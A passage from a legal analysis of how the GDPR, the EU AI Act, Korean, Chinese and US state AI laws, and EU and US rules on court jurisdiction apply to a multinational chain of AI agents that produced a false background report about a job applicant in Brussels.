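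These cases are less helpful against a model company several steps removed from the person harmed. OpenAI and DeepSeek had accepted Europeans as users of their own services, but in the example, the Californian company sold access to a reseller in Singapore, and the applicant never used its model.

### How far an order reaches

Even when the GDPR covers a foreign company, a European regulator may not be able to require changes to its service worldwide. The leading case is *Google v. CNIL*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019. The French regulator, CNIL, had ordered Google to remove certain links from the results of searches for people's names on every version of its search engine. Google removed them from its European versions and blocked them for users who appeared to be in France. CNIL fined it €100,000 for not removing them everywhere.

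The Court found that EU law covered Google's processing because its search engine was closely tied to the advertising business of its French office. But it held that EU law did not require Google to remove the links worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for all EU countries and, if necessary, take steps that prevented or seriously discouraged people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The Court reasoned that countries balance privacy against access to information differently, and that the EU legislature had not chosen to impose its balance on the rest of the world.

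The Court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal in a suitable case. The judgment concerned links that the public could find by searching. If the Indian firm instead keeps a false report about the applicant in a private database, nobody else has much interest in reading it, so the argument for limiting correction to Europe is weaker.

Limiting an order to one country can be difficult. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that the deletion order could end its business. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images came with location data, although after a settlement in Illinois it had blocked images it could link to that state. A company that cannot tell which people in its images live in the UK may have to choose between deleting too little and deleting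 nearly everything.

### Transfers from hop to hop

Chapter V of the GDPR also sets rules for sending personal data out of the EU. A transfer occurs when a company subject to the GDPR for the processing sends the data to a separate company outside the EU, or lets that company access the data, even remotely. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case about staff in China who could access European users' data, and TikTok appealed.

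The sender normally needs one of two legal grounds for the transfer. The first is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission recognises that a country protects data well enough. The UK has one, and another covers American companies that join a certification scheme, but India and Singapore have none. Without one, the sender can use *appropriate safeguards*, most often standard contractual clauses that the Commission has approved. The sender must also check whether the law at the destination would let the recipient comply with those safeguards. Narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent, suit occasional transfers better than a service that runs all day.

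Article 44 extends this protection to *onward transfers*, in which the first recipient sends the data to another company or country. In the example, the data start moving before the report exists, because the London agency must send the applicant's details to order the check:

1. The applicant sends her application to London. This is not a transfer under the GDPR, because she discloses her own data.
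2. The London agency sends her details to the Indian firm. UK transfer rules apply, and EU rules apply too if the agency falls within Article 3 for this work.
3. The Indian firm sends a request through Singapore to California. The contract with London should restrict both hops, and the firm must also follow Chapter V itself if the GDPR covers it.
4. The answer comes back the same way. When the firm's first agent passes it to the second, there is no transfer, because both belong to the same company.
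5. The London agency sends the French report to Lyon. UK law permits this without extra safeguards because it treats EU countries as adequate.

If the EU GDPR does not apply to the London agency, then perhaps no company in this sequence made an EU transfer. The applicant would have taken her data out of the EU herself, and only UK transfer rules would protect it on the way to India.

A company that signs the standard clauses accepts contractual duties, and the person whose data it receives can enforce many of them as if she had signed the contract. The applicant could therefore have a claim against a company that the GDPR does not reach directly, though signing does not bring that company within Article 3. The clauses only help her if each company has passed the obligations on to the next.

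### Agents that choose their own tools

These rules assume that somebody knows who will receive the data, and where, before sending them. That assumption may not hold when an agent chooses its tools as it works. Suppose the Indian firm's agent finds a public-records service in a country nobody had considered and searches it for the applicant's name and date of birth. The search discloses her data even if it finds nothing.

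Even if the controller has given general permission for subcontractors, the processor must announce new ones in advance so that the controller can object. If an agent discovers a service and calls it two seconds later, the controller has no time to object. Cloud routing also means that even an approved supplier may process successive requests in different countries.

The practical solution is to restrict which tools the agent can use. The company can approve a list of tools, sign the necessary contracts, set the processing regions where the supplier allows it, and block every other tool that would receive personal data. The agent could still choose freely from the list. This makes the agent somewhat less useful, but instructing it to "comply with the GDPR" would not put the missing contracts in place.

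A company might instead remove the applicant's name before it sends a request. That can work for translating a report or checking its grammar, but it works badly for a background check because the tool cannot search for a person without information that identifies her.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed GDPR amendments in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal did not change the tests in Article 3, but it would have changed the definition of personal data. Information would not have counted as personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. The GDPR might then not have applied to the reseller's handling of a coded file, even if the Indian firm could still match the file to a name.

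National governments opposed the new definition. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for *pseudonymised* data, which identify someone only in combination with other information. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of the amendments its members have proposed on data protection and privacy. The present GDPR therefore still applies, and the proposed definition would make little difference to a report that names the applicant.

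### Applying the tests to the example

The employer in Lyon is the simplest case. The GDPR applies because the employer has its establishment in France and handled the report while recruiting for that establishment. The applicant can use her right of access to ask the employer for a copy of her data and any available information about where the data came from, which may lead her to London.

The UK GDPR covers the London agency because it is established in the UK, even though the applicant lives in Belgium. Whether the EU GDPR also applies depends on how the agency finds candidates. If it advertises jobs in Lyon to people in France and Belgium and invites them to register, it offers them a service, even if only employers pay. If it recruits from people already in the UK and she happened to apply from Brussels, it is doubtful that the agency meets the services test. Its contract with the French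 employer would not be enough, because the test concerns offers to individuals.

The Indian firm offers applicants no goods or services, so whether the GDPR applies to it depends mainly on the monitoring test. If its agent gathered years of posts and news about the applicant's life in Brussels and turned them into a score for employers, the GDPR would probably apply, because this resembles Clearview's processing with a score added. A single search of an official register is much less like monitoring, and the Upper Tribunal accepted that merely gathering data may not be enough. The behaviour must also have taken place in the EU. If the firm had examined only her earlier career in Canada, the monitoring test would not be met, even though she now lives in Belgium.

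The firm might still fall under the GDPR through the London agency. If the agency monitors candidates and the check is part of that monitoring, the reasoning in *Clearview* would cover the firm as a separate controller. If the agency only offers candidates a service, the argument is less certain, because the judges did not decide whether the services test extends to a controller that makes no offer itself. The UK GDPR would not cover the firm in that case, since its tests for foreign companies apply only to data about people in the UK.

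If the GDPR covers the firm's background check, it probably also covers the reseller when it relays data for the check as a processor. Any copies the reseller kept for its own purposes would need a separate test. A short-lived security log is unlikely to amount to monitoring, but a searchable file on job applicants could.

Later in the same check, the Californian company may also come within the GDPR as a processor. Having an Irish office would not settle whether the GDPR applies. If the office sells only to European customers, it has little connection with a request that an Indian firm sent through Singapore. The company might argue that having the office exempts it from the services and monitoring tests, because Article 3(2) refers to companies "not established in the Union". A court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would put a company with an unrelated Irish office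 in a better position than one with no office.

| Company | Does the EU GDPR apply? | Facts that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, Lyon | Yes | It recruits for its French establishment |
| Recruitment agency, London | Probably, if it seeks candidates in the EU; the UK GDPR applies anyway | Where it advertises and whom it invites to register |
| Background-check firm, India | Probably, if it profiles her life in the EU | What the agent collected, over what period, and for what use |
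| Reseller, Singapore | Probably, for data it relays, if the GDPR covers the check | Whether it followed instructions, and why it kept any copies |
| Model company, California | Uncertain | Whether it acted as a processor for the check, and what any EU office does |

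## Testing whether AI laws apply

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, while AI laws regulate systems and models and use different tests to decide which companies they apply to. A company outside the GDPR may therefore still have duties under the EU AI Act or an AI law elsewhere, so the applicant in Brussels has to check each company in the chain again under those laws.

### Three ways into the EU AI Act

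Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows the text after the amendments of July 2026, which left this paragraph alone. Three of its rules matter most for a chain of agents:

- *Supply on the EU market:* the Act covers a provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU. The provider can be based anywhere.
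- *A deployer in the EU:* the Act covers a deployer that is established or located in the EU, wherever the system came from.
- *Output used in the EU:* the Act covers a provider or deployer outside the EU if the output of its AI system is used in the EU.

"Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. Selling access through an API is enough, according to the Act's preamble. If the Californian company sells API access to customers in Paris, those sales give it the duties of a model provider, regardless of the Indian firm's involvement.

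Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that builds a foreign model into a system and sells the system in the EU also brings the model onto the EU market. The model's developer normally remains its provider, but if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution and use, the company that built the system becomes the provider.

The market and deployer rules resemble ordinary product safety law, but the output rule is new. Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that the output rule mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. It therefore doesn't cover a company that supplies only a model, and doesn't supply it in the EU, even if one of the model's answers ends up in Lyon.

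The line between a model and a system is hard to draw. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, relies on a common description of an AI system as one or more models combined with other components. A company that answers API requests with a model, its own search tool and a set of filters may therefore be running a system, even if it sells the product as a model. Pistillo also argues that the output doesn't have to be sold, so a developer that runs a system abroad and shares the results with its own staff in the EU could meet the output rule.

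Article 2(1) also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union". According to Bartylla, the European Parliament's version of this line was limited to systems supplied in the EU, and there is no evidence that negotiators changed the policy when they changed the wording. On this reading, the line would protect people against companies the Act already covers, but would not extend the Act to new ones. The surrounding text supports this reading, because the market and output rules expressly mention companies outside the EU and this line does not.

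The Act doesn't apply to systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, or to testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

### Whether the output must be meant for the EU

Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble, to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot overrule an article. The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains the output rule with the example of an EU company that hires a foreign firm to do work with a high-risk system. The firm receives data from the EU, runs the system abroad and sends back only the output. Without the output rule, the EU company could avoid the Act by keeping the system outside the EU.

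The recital describes the rule as covering output "intended to be used in the Union", but Article 2 does not mention intention. Bartylla reports that the European Parliament had proposed including intent in a binding provision, and that it was moved to the recital during negotiations.

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (Hickman and Harper, 2024) shows how far Article 2 of the Act reaches if intent is irrelevant. In its example, a British design company uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. Read literally, Article 2 then covers the design company. A contract forbidding use in the EU would not have prevented this, because the customer could break it.

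The European Commission took a narrower view in its July 2026 guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50. Under point 10, if a foreign provider's system is not on the EU market or in service there, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU should not by itself give the provider duties under Article 50. Under point 13, a foreign deployer has duties if it foresees that people will use the output in the EU, for example because it directs or authorises distribution there. It has none if the content arrives through channels it could not foresee or control. The British design company would be free of these duties.

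The wording still leaves room for argument. If a provider's terms forbid use in the EU but many of its customers obviously serve Europeans, the provider could argue that every European use is unauthorised. A regulator could reply that unauthorised use does not count *alone*, but that this provider also knew about it and did nothing. Point 13 is unclear about a deployer that expects European use but has no say in it, since its examples are about directing and authorising. Under point 10, authorities may still treat the output itself as non-compliant when its provider has no duties.

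These guidelines are non-binding and concern only Article 50, so a court could read Article 2 more broadly in a case about a prohibited practice. But it would be strange for the same sentence to have two meanings. The Commission's reading is more reasonable, because the literal reading makes a company's duties depend on what strangers do with its work. The weakness of the Commission's reading is that the legislature could easily have put the recital's words into the article but did not. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) still lists the meaning of "used" among the questions that need careful interpretation.

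They also warn that a company outside the Act may still have to meet its standards because European customers demand it in contracts. Such a clause creates a duty to the customer but does not by itself bring the company under the Act.

### Bartylla's test

Bartylla focuses on where the use takes place, and distinguishes outsourcing from what he calls offshoring. In outsourcing, one company runs the system and delivers the output to the company that ordered it, as in recital 22. In his view, the output counts as used in the EU if the supplier would have placed the system on the EU market by delivering the system itself instead.

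In offshoring, the company that wants the output runs the system itself in another country. One of his examples is a foreign business that evaluates applications at its headquarters abroad for a job in the EU. He would apply these tests in order:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. A system that cools a server farm in Canada is used in Canada, even if people in the EU depend on the servers.
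2. If another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, that law's territorial scope decides. For the evaluation of job applicants, this could be the GDPR.
3. In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

The main argument for relying on other EU laws is that the legislature set their limits deliberately. EU banking law, for instance, does not cover a customer's relationship with a foreign bank if the customer alone initiated it, and Bartylla sees no sign that the AI Act was meant to undo such compromises. Companies would also find the result easier to predict.

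The obvious objection to using the GDPR's tests to decide whether the AI Act applies is that a legislature that wanted those tests could have copied them into the Act. The approach also brings in the GDPR's uncertainties. If it is unclear whether a single search of a public register amounts to monitoring, it is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to that search.

Bartylla doubts that a requirement of intent would change many results. A provider usually doesn't care where the output goes, so the intent would have to be the deployer's or user's. He thinks knowledge should be enough. He would protect providers through the principle of proportionality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The person using the output triggers the rule, but most of the duties fall on the provider. He considers this disproportionate if the provider has done everything reasonable to prevent use in the EU,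 such as building warnings into the system. Providers have to do less under Point 10, because a use that nobody could foresee doesn't count even if the provider took no precautions.

### Three difficult outputs

Suppose a firm in Toronto uses AI to summarise a market study for a local client. The client's AI system cuts the summary to a paragraph and sends it to the client's office in Paris. The EU AI Act probably covers the client, which knew where the paragraph was going. The firm can argue that its summary was used only in Toronto and that the Paris office used a different text. But if a second summary always exempted the firm that produced the first, anyone could avoid the Act by adding one, which is the kind of evasion recital 22 is meant to prevent.

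Under the Commission's approach, the firm is covered only if it could foresee the use in Paris, and the number of summaries matters less. Bartylla's outsourcing test probably would not cover the firm, because supplying its system to a client in Toronto would not have placed the system on the EU market. The two approaches could give different answers if the client had mentioned its Paris office, because the use would then be foreseeable but the direct customer would still be Canadian.

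Suppose the Toronto firm reads an applicant's employment history, gives her 31 out of 100, deletes the text and sends the score to an employer in Madrid. The score is itself an output, because the Act's preamble counts predictions and recommendations as outputs. The firm knew its customer was in Madrid, and Bartylla's outsourcing test also points to the EU. Points 10 and 13 can serve only as an analogy, because Article 50 mostly covers generated content and conversations.

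The law is harder to apply to a different company whose AI system wrote the employment history. None of that text reached Madrid, and with that text gone, it may be impossible to show that it affected the score. Inserting a human decision-maker adds another difficulty because, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) observes, it makes it debatable whether the output used in the EU comes from an AI system. If a Toronto recruiter reads the score and writes "not recommended", the firm can claim that Madrid relied on her opinion. The Commission's guidelines address a similar argument about chatbots, saying that the mere possibility of human review should not be used to avoid the duty to disclose the AI. A court should likewise ask whether the recruiter formed her own view or merely put the score into words.

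Suppose a Brazilian company posts a deepfake of a celebrity on a public website. Point 13 treats posting it publicly as foreseeing use in the EU, so the company must label the deepfake even if it never thought about Europe. This goes well beyond the GDPR's services test, which requires targeting. Bartylla would decide by the affected person's location, and admits that this gives EU law a very broad reach. He doesn't explain whether the affected person is the celebrity or the viewer.

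The result changes if the company shares the deepfake only with a small private group in Brazil and a stranger copies it to a French forum. The company could argue that it neither foresaw nor controlled how the deepfake reached the forum. The provider of the image generator has a stronger argument under point 10 if it doesn't offer the generator in the EU.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It uses an effects test, covering conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, even without a local office or an intention to serve Koreans. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as revenue or number of Korean users, must appoint a representative in the country.

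If the employer in the example were in Seoul, the Act would probably cover the Indian firm. The rejected applicant would not be a "user", because the statute uses that word for people who receive an AI product or service and has a separate term for people whom the product affects. But selling background checks to Korean employers would affect the Korean market. It is harder to say whether one check, sold through London, would have enough effect, because the statute sets no minimum.

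China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. A company that offers such a service through an API also counts as a provider. The Measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A background check for one employer in Shanghai would therefore probably fall outside them, though other Chinese laws could apply.

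If a foreign service reaches the mainland public and breaks the rules, the Measures require China's internet regulator to have the relevant bodies take technical steps against it. These can include blocking the service, which China can do on its own territory without the foreign company's cooperation.

### American state laws

American states use different connecting factors to decide whether their AI laws apply. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who does business in the state, produces a product or service that its residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. The application of California's AI Transparency Act depends on whether a system is publicly accessible in the state. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covers the most powerful models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

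California's SB 53 defines the developers it covers by the computing power they used in training, without mentioning location. Pistillo notes that the largest developers' duties include managing catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The lack of a stated geographic limit does not make the law apply worldwide, because California courts presume that state laws do not cover conduct outside the state unless the legislature made clear that they do.

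| Law | What connects a foreign company to it | Would it cover a foreign background check sold to one local employer? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An effect on the Korean market or users | Probably |
| China's generative AI Measures | A service to the mainland public | Probably not |
| Texas's AI statute | Business in Texas, use by its residents, or development or deployment there | Probably |
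| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model | No, unless the firm trained one |
| New York's RAISE Act | A very large model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | No, unless the firm developed one |

Even if an AI law applies, it may achieve little. The Texas statute mainly forbids harmful uses that the company intended, such as deliberate unlawful discrimination, so a careless false statement about a conviction would probably not breach it. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the statute.

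The US Constitution also limits the states. It gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside commerce or burden it too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork came from other states, so the ban in effect controlled farming there. The Supreme Court held that this effect did not make the ban invalid. It distinguished the ban from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere with no connection to the state.

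By this reasoning, Texas can probably set conditions for a background check that an employer in Austin buys, even if an Indian firm produces it. It could not regulate the firm's sale to a customer in London merely because the firm also has customers in Austin. Courts will probably hear more cases about these limits, since a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

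### Which AI Act duties apply now

A company can fall within the AI Act and still have few duties, because the Act applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the most demanding ones. As of early December 2026, the timetable is:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025; new bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
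| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with the later date for marking by older systems |
| High-risk systems on the Act's own list, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not suspend any duty already in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

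The most important change for the applicant is the postponement of the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission, providers of high-risk systems such as recruitment tools will have to manage risks, check data quality and test accuracy, and deployers will have to assign a person to oversee the system. These duties are not yet compulsory. Article 25 is in the same postponed chapter, so a company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system does not yet take over the provider's duties under that article.

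A system that is already on the market on 2 December 2027 will come under the EU AI Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A foreign system that the Act covers only because of its output may not get this exception. The exception is for systems "placed on the market or put into service", and the Act defines the market as the EU market, which such a system never entered. It would be odd to treat a company more strictly because it had stayed out of the EU, so a court might well extend the exception to these systems.

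Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. An applicant could argue that the right already exists because the Act's list of recruitment tools is public and unambiguous. A company would answer that no such tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. The text supports the company's argument better, but the applicant loses nothing by requesting an explanation.

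### The example, hop by hop

*Hop 1, California to Singapore.* If the Californian company supplies only a model, the output rule doesn't apply to it. If it sells the model in the EU, it has duties as a model provider on matters such as technical documentation, copyright and, for the most advanced models, systemic risks. These duties would not require it to correct a false statement about one person. If it supplies a whole system, it can rely on point 10 for Article 50, because a request from a Singapore reseller gave it little reason to expect a reader in Lyon. That argument would be weaker if the prompt mentioned a French address or a job in Lyon.

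*Hop 2, Singapore to India.* Even if the reseller counts as a provider because it sells an AI system under its own name, it can't easily foresee where its customer's reports will go. A reseller that advertises to companies screening candidates for European jobs would find that harder to argue.

*Hop 3, between the Indian firm's agents.* The firm is both provider and deployer of its agents, and the employer in Lyon used the French report. The firm's best defence is that it sold to London and didn't know the report would be used in France. Translating the report into French makes this hard to believe, although the reader could have been in Geneva or Montreal. If the order mentioned a job in Lyon, it would show that the firm knew.

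Bartylla's test gives a less certain answer for the Indian firm. The firm's direct customer was in London, so supplying the system to that customer would not have placed it on the EU market. Bartylla doesn't address a chain in which the customer passes the output on. If a court treated the whole chain as an evaluation abroad for a job in the EU, whether the AI Act applied would depend on the GDPR's scope, and the firm would probably be covered if it had profiled the applicant's life in Brussels.

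*Hop 4, India to London.* The score was used in London, outside the EU, and never reached Lyon. The firm can therefore argue that the output rule covers the French report but not the score. The applicant would answer that the score caused the agency's agent to flag her and the flag affected a job in France. Her argument is stronger if the agency told the employer about the flag.

*Hop 5, London to Lyon.* Of the foreign companies, the London agency is the clearest case for applying the Act, because it deployed its own agent for a French employer and knew where the agent's output was going. Under Bartylla's outsourcing test, supplying that agent to the employer would have placed the agent on the EU market. If the employer used its own AI tool to rank the candidates, it is a deployer in the EU and the Act covers it directly.

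The token in the example dates the background check to September 2026. The Act's recruitment duties did not then apply to any of these companies. The main duties that might have applied were to mark the French report as artificial and to tell people they were dealing with agents. If the applicant suspects a breach, she can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority could impose a fine, but the Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to claim her €60,000 under another law.

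## Finding a court that can hear the claim

A law can apply to a company even when a particular court has no jurisdiction over that company. Benvenuti's *Private International Law as a Means to Project EU Digital Values Abroad* describes this mismatch in EU law. The GDPR and the EU's AI rules reach companies abroad, but the EU's general rules on jurisdiction normally apply only to defendants domiciled in the Union. The applicant in Brussels therefore has to check jurisdiction separately for each company she wants to sue. She also has to check how much of her €60,000 each court could award, because some courts may deal only with the damage in their own country.

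### Suing a company based in the EU

The general rules are in Brussels I Recast, also called Brussels I bis. Under Article 4, a claimant can sue a company in the country where it is domiciled, meaning where it has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. The courts there can hear the whole claim, wherever the loss arose. A French court could therefore award the applicant all €60,000 against the employer in Lyon.

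Article 7(2) adds another option for a *tort*, a civil wrong such as defamation or negligence that does not depend on a contract. The claimant can sue in the courts for the place where the harmful event occurred. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as covering both the place of the harmful act and the place where the claimant felt the harm (Treppoz, 2026, *Deepfakes and Private International Law*).

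A place does not count as the place of harm just because the claimant became poorer there. In *Kronhofer* (2004), a man living in Austria lost money he had transferred to an investment account in Germany. The Court held that having his home and most of his assets in Austria was not enough to let him sue there.

Consumers have a stronger right to sue at home, even against a trader outside the EU, if the trader directed its business at their country and the dispute is about a contract within that business. This is unlikely to help the applicant, because she has no contract with the model company, the reseller or the Indian firm. She may have one with the London agency if she registered with it, but a consumer is someone acting outside her trade or profession, and looking for work probably doesn't qualify.

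### All of the damage or only the local part

The rules on how much a court can award come from newspaper cases. In *Shevill* (1995), a French newspaper carrying an allegedly defamatory article had sold more than 200,000 copies in France and about 230 in England and Wales. The Court of Justice held that the claimant could sue for all the damage where the publisher was established. She could also sue in any other country where the newspaper circulated, but only for the damage to her reputation there. Lawyers call the second option the mosaic rule.

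In *eDate* (2011), the Court extended the rules to the internet. It decided two cases together, about an Austrian website's report on a German murderer and a British newspaper's online article on a French actor. It held that a person can also claim all the damage in the country where they have their *centre of interests*, usually where they live, because a court there can best assess how online material has affected them. Treppoz calls this "a small revolution", because EU law had normally made claimants sue in the defendant's home court.

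*Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) concerned an Estonian company that a Swedish trade association had put on an online blacklist. The Court held that a company also has a centre of interests, which is in the country where it does most of its business, even if it is registered elsewhere. It also held that a request to correct or remove online content is "single and indivisible", so a court that can award damages only for local harm cannot order a correction or removal.

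That left some doubt about whether the mosaic rule had survived for damages. The Court settled the question in *Gtflix* (2021). A Czech film company had sued in France over disparaging online remarks by a director living in Hungary, seeking both removal and compensation. The Court held that a French court could award compensation for damage in France if the remarks were accessible there, even though it could not order their removal.

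To see what these judgments would mean for the €60,000, suppose that an Irish company had published the false report on a public website and that the applicant's centre of interests is in Belgium:

- An Irish court could award €60,000 and order the company to take the report down.
- A Belgian court could do the same.
- A French court could award only the €20,000 that arose in France, and could not order removal.

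If she had built her career in France and only lived in Belgium, the French court might instead be able to award €60,000 and the Belgian court €40,000.

In the actual example, software passed the report to a few companies, and nobody published it. *eDate* relied on the fact that people everywhere can open a web page, so a court might return to *Shevill* and look for the countries where somebody received the report. No one received it in Belgium, so the employer could argue that her Belgian losses, like those in *Kronhofer*, are only the financial consequences of something that happened elsewhere.

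She could reply that her reputation as a job candidate is centred in Belgium and that a digital file can spread as easily as a web page, but the employer's argument fits the judgments better. Under Article 7(2) alone, a Belgian court could have jurisdiction over €60,000, €40,000 or nothing, so France is the safer place to sue the employer in tort.

### Suing a company outside the EU

Four of the five companies in the chain are outside the EU, including the London agency, since the UK no longer applies Brussels I bis. For most claims against such companies, each EU country's courts apply their own national rules on jurisdiction under Article 6 of the regulation. The main exceptions concern consumers, employees and contracts that name an EU court.

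National rules often resemble the EU ones. Treppoz notes that most countries recognise the jurisdiction of courts in the place of the tort. Belgium's code of private international law gives its courts jurisdiction over a tort claim if the harmful act took place in Belgium, or, where damage occurred there, to the extent of that damage. On the second ground, a Belgian court could award at most €40,000 against the Indian firm, and the firm could again argue that the Belgian losses are indirect.

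A more useful French rule lets a claimant who sues several defendants choose the court where any one of them lives. French courts also apply it to foreign defendants if the claims are closely connected. Brussels I bis has a similar rule, but the Court of Justice has held that it covers only co-defendants domiciled in the EU. By suing the employer in Lyon, the applicant could probably use the French rule to bring in the London agency and the Indian firm, since all the claims concern the same false statement. The court could then hear the claim for the full €60,000.

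Some national rules go much further. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French nationals sue foreigners in France even if the dispute has no other connection with the country. It does not apply against defendants domiciled in the EU, but if the applicant were French, she could use it against every other company in the chain.

### The home court under the GDPR

Article 79 of the GDPR gives the applicant a separate basis for suing in a Belgian court. A person can sue a controller or processor in an EU country where it has an establishment. She can also sue in the EU country where she habitually lives, unless the defendant is a public authority using its official powers. Article 82 applies the same rule to claims for compensation.

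Article 79 does not require the defendant to be domiciled in the EU, and its wording does not limit the court to local damage. A Belgian court could therefore award €60,000 against the London agency or the Indian firm without the difficulties over publication and indirect loss that arise under Article 7(2).

However, the GDPR must apply to the company's processing. The Indian firm would argue that it never monitored the applicant's behaviour in the EU, and if the court agreed, she would lose both the legal basis for her claim and her ground for suing in Belgium. Article 79 covers only claims under the GDPR, so she would need another ground of jurisdiction to add a claim for defamation, although Belgian law lets its courts hear some closely connected claims together.

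### When an American court can summon a company

In the United States, the Constitution's Due Process Clause limits a state court's power over out-of-state defendants. A claimant can sue a company on any claim where the company is "at home", normally the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. The Californian company can therefore be sued in California over claims that arose anywhere. Where the company is not at home, the claimant needs *specific jurisdiction*, which depends on the connection between the defendant, the state and the dispute.

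*Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025), a federal appeals decision, sets out the usual three-part test for jurisdiction. The defendant must have deliberately directed its activities at the state or done business there, the claim must arise out of or relate to those activities, and jurisdiction must be reasonable.

The Supreme Court explained what counts as directing a tort at a state in *Calder v. Jones* (1984). It allowed an actress who lived in California to sue a newspaper's Florida staff in California over an allegedly libellous story, because they had aimed the story at California and knew she would suffer most of the harm there. But in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court held that knowing where the victim lives is not enough. A police officer had seized cash from two gamblers at an airport in Georgia, and they could not sue him in Nevada merely because he knew they had ties to Nevada.

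In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim can "relate to" a company's business in a state even if that business did not cause the injury. Ford had made and first sold the cars outside the two states where they crashed, and argued that nothing it did in those states had caused the accidents. The Court found the connection sufficient because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states.

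*Briskin* applied these principles to a company that works behind the scenes. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear on his phone from a Californian shop. Shopify, a Canadian company, ran the checkout under the shop's name. He alleged that Shopify had installed tracking cookies on his phone without his consent and used the data to build profiles for sale. Shopify said it had contact with California only because the shop's customers happened to be there.

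The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed by ten judges to one. Shopify knew from its location data that the phone was in California and had chosen to collect the data as part of its regular business. The majority also dropped an earlier requirement that a defendant treat the state differently from others. They reasoned that this requirement would let a company target all 50 states and avoid being sued over that conduct in nearly all of them.

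Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, criticises the ruling for leaving its limits unclear. It could cover only companies that process a transaction while knowing the customer's location, or it could cover any website that places a file on a visitor's device. He also cannot see how Shopify could have avoided California, since few retailers would buy a checkout service that excluded the state. The dissenting judge warned that companies would have to block whole states to stay out of those states' courts.

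Goldman reports in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* that the trial court dismissed Briskin's claims in January 2026, partly because he had no evidence that Shopify was already following the alleged practices when he made his purchase in 2019. Goldman asks whether California still has jurisdiction if Shopify never broke California law. It probably does, because a court normally decides jurisdiction at the start of a case on plausible allegations, and a defendant's later win on the facts does not mean the court lacked jurisdiction.

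Other federal judges have been more cautious. In *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a pizza chain had not aimed at Pennsylvania merely by using software that recorded visits to its national website. The Supreme Court could have clarified the law in a case alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed young people in Vermont. SCOTUSblog's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont* describes the issue as whether a "forum-agnostic" business model, one that treats every state alike, can support specific jurisdiction. *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed* (Whitehurst, 2026) reports that the Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in May. Declining to hear a case sets no precedent, so the disagreement remains.

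These limits come from the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. In *Fuld v. PLO* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not put the same limits on federal courts. Congress could therefore write an AI statute that lets claimants bring foreign companies into federal court more easily than state law can allow.

### Is a model company like a component maker?

*Briskin* does not settle whether a court has jurisdiction over a model company that never deals with the injured person. Older cases about parts and machinery may be closer to that situation. Suppose the applicant and the employer were both in Nevada, and the Californian company's answer still reached them through Singapore, India and London. Could she sue the model company there?

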